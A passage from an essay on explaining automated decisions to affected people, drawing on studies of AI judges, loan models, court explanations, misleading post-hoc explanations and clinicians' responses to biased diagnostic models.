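The public seems to judge human and machine decisions differently. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia found that people rated human judges as fairer than AI judges, though in some circumstances they saw the AI court as no less fair. The gap seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about whether the parties had a chance to speak or whether the judge understood them. If so, part of the apparent double standard is a factual belief about which judge does a better job, and evidence could change it.

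### Explaining how the rule was made

Even a complete description of a rule may not show whether the rule is acceptable. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, separate two problems that people often confuse. A model is inscrutable if its rules are too complex for anyone to understand by inspection. It is nonintuitive if people can understand the rules but can't tell by intuition why the statistical relationships behind them hold. Their argument is:

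1. To judge whether a rule is acceptable, people need to know why it is the rule, as well as what it says.
2. They usually fill this gap with intuition.
3. Machine learning is most valuable when it finds patterns that nobody would have guessed, and intuition can't judge those.
4. So people also need an account of how the developers made the model, including the options they rejected and the constraints they worked under.

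A rule that treats asthma as protective is odd enough that people can intuitively tell something is wrong. But suppose a lender's readable model gives extra points to people who apply on a Tuesday. An applicant could fully understand this rule and still not know whether it reflects a real pattern, comes from an accident of the data, or stands in for something the lender shouldn't use.

Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* applies a similar idea to organisations that divide decision-making among several groups. In a bank, directors might set the goal of affordable lending, data scientists would turn it into a model, and loan officers would apply the model to individual files. Each group needs explanations from the others. If the model is inscrutable, officers can't easily tell the data scientists that it has missed something, and it is harder to judge whether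 the rule will work in unusual cases, such as the applicant with modest income and very low rent. Strandburg thinks that explaining other things, such as the model's design and purpose, can still serve many of the purposes that explanations have traditionally served in rulemaking.

Kolářová and Schmude (2025) argue in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* that affected people should receive justifications as well as descriptions of the system. In a paper that MINT Research summarises, the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that governing power must be widely known and open to challenge, and that opaque systems may make this impossible. His argument makes explanation a duty to the public, which is appropriate when no single applicant could detect a fault.

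The main weakness is that nobody decided to drop the rent. That happened during training, so the lender could keep careful minutes of its meetings and list every design choice without recording it. By contrast, good records would have exposed decisions that people made, such as predicting cost instead of need in the care-management software, or replacing caseworkers' comments with a 1 or a 0 in Rotterdam.

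A defender of this position could require the records to include tests of the finished model. If the lender had to report what happened when it changed only the rent, it would either discover the fault or have to admit that it hadn't checked. With that addition, the position can help the applicant, though mostly because of the test.

### Explanations and acceptance

Experiments can't settle what lenders owe people, but they can show how explanations affect the people who receive them. Courts are one setting where these effects matter. According to the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), judges across His Majesty's Courts and Tribunals Service now have access to Microsoft Copilot, although this doesn't mean that it helps decide cases.

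Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked (a process explanation), another learned how it had reached its recommendation (an outcome explanation), and the rest got no explanation. ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release from November 2026, gives these average scores on a seven-point scale:

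| Measure | No explanation | With explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (process), 4.33 (outcome) |

People's sense that the court was treating them with respect seemed to matter most, and the researchers attribute 61% to 72% of the link between explanations and trust to it. The results are good evidence that explanations make people more willing to accept an unfavourable decision, at least an imaginary one. But even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed above the midpoint of the scale.

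Other experiments also link explanations to trust, though not uniformly. Schoeffer, Kuehl and Machowski (2022) gave people different amounts of information about an automated loan system. The amount affected how fairly people felt they had been informed, and those who felt better informed tended to find the system more trustworthy. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025) found that trust depended heavily on whether explanations were clear and relevant. But Esch, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *AI Resource Allocation*, concluded that the effect of transparency on people's perceptions is more nuanced than researchers had thought.

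A fall in appeals could be good or bad, depending on which appeals disappear. Suppose half of a court's decisions are faulty. These invented figures show what might happen with two kinds of explanation:

| | Appeals against faulty decisions | Appeals against sound decisions | All appeals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Reassuring explanation | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Informative explanation | 70% | 10% | 40% |

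Both explanations reduce appeals by the same amount, but only the informative one helps people tell faulty decisions from sound ones, as the gap between the first two columns shows. The published figures from Dublin give only average intentions to appeal, so they measure acceptance rather than the ability to detect an error.

A misleading explanation can also raise trust. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani showed this in *"How do I fool you?"* (2020) with a model for deciding whether to grant bail that used race and gender, which the participants considered unacceptable. They produced explanations that closely matched the model's decisions but replaced race and gender with acceptable inputs correlated with them. People who knew the field were much more willing to trust the model after reading these explanations than after reading ones that mentioned race and gender.

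An explanation could hide the applicant's missing rent in the same way, by describing a sensible rule that usually gives the same answer as the model. According to *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), Durán's later work counts the social processes through which communities come to accept a model among the signs that it is reliable. But acceptance is weak evidence of reliability if misleading explanations can produce it.

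### Whether explanations help people find the error

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some participants saw how the model weighted each feature, while others saw only the same model's predictions. As expected, people who saw a short list of weights were better at predicting what the model would do. But people who saw the weights were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments. The researchers suspect that the extra information overloaded them.

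This result gives some reason to doubt that a loan officer could catch a bad rule by reading it. But the experiment tested only whether people could spot an error in a single case. Reading a rule to judge whether it is sensible is a different task, and the doctors who questioned the asthma rule were judging the rule itself.

In a 2023 study, Jabbour and colleagues tested how 457 hospital clinicians responded to AI predictions made for the wrong reasons. The clinicians diagnosed patients who had acute respiratory failure, and some of the predictions they saw came from deliberately biased models. One model was biased towards predicting pneumonia in patients aged 80 or older. The AI explanations were chest X-rays with the areas that had influenced the model highlighted, so a biased model's explanation could highlight areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

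Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Biased predictions lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily have been chance. So the explanations did little to protect clinicians from a model that was using the wrong reason, even though they showed signs of the problem on the screen. Clearer explanations might work better, since a highlighted patch of an X-ray is much harder to interpret than a sentence saying that the model relied on age.

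A missing reason may be even harder to notice. In a 1978 experiment by Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, people saw a diagram of possible reasons why a car won't start and estimated how often each was the cause. Those who saw the full diagram assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram without several major causes and assigned only 14% to "all other problems", when they should have assigned about 47% to account for the missing causes. Experienced mechanics also underestimated how much was missing.

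The experiment didn't involve AI, but the applicant faces a similar task. A refusal letter that lists her income and credit history looks complete, and she would have to notice by herself that it doesn't mention rent. The lender could help by listing every premise of its intended rule and how much each one changed the result, so that she would see a zero next to rent. None of these experiments tested a letter like that.
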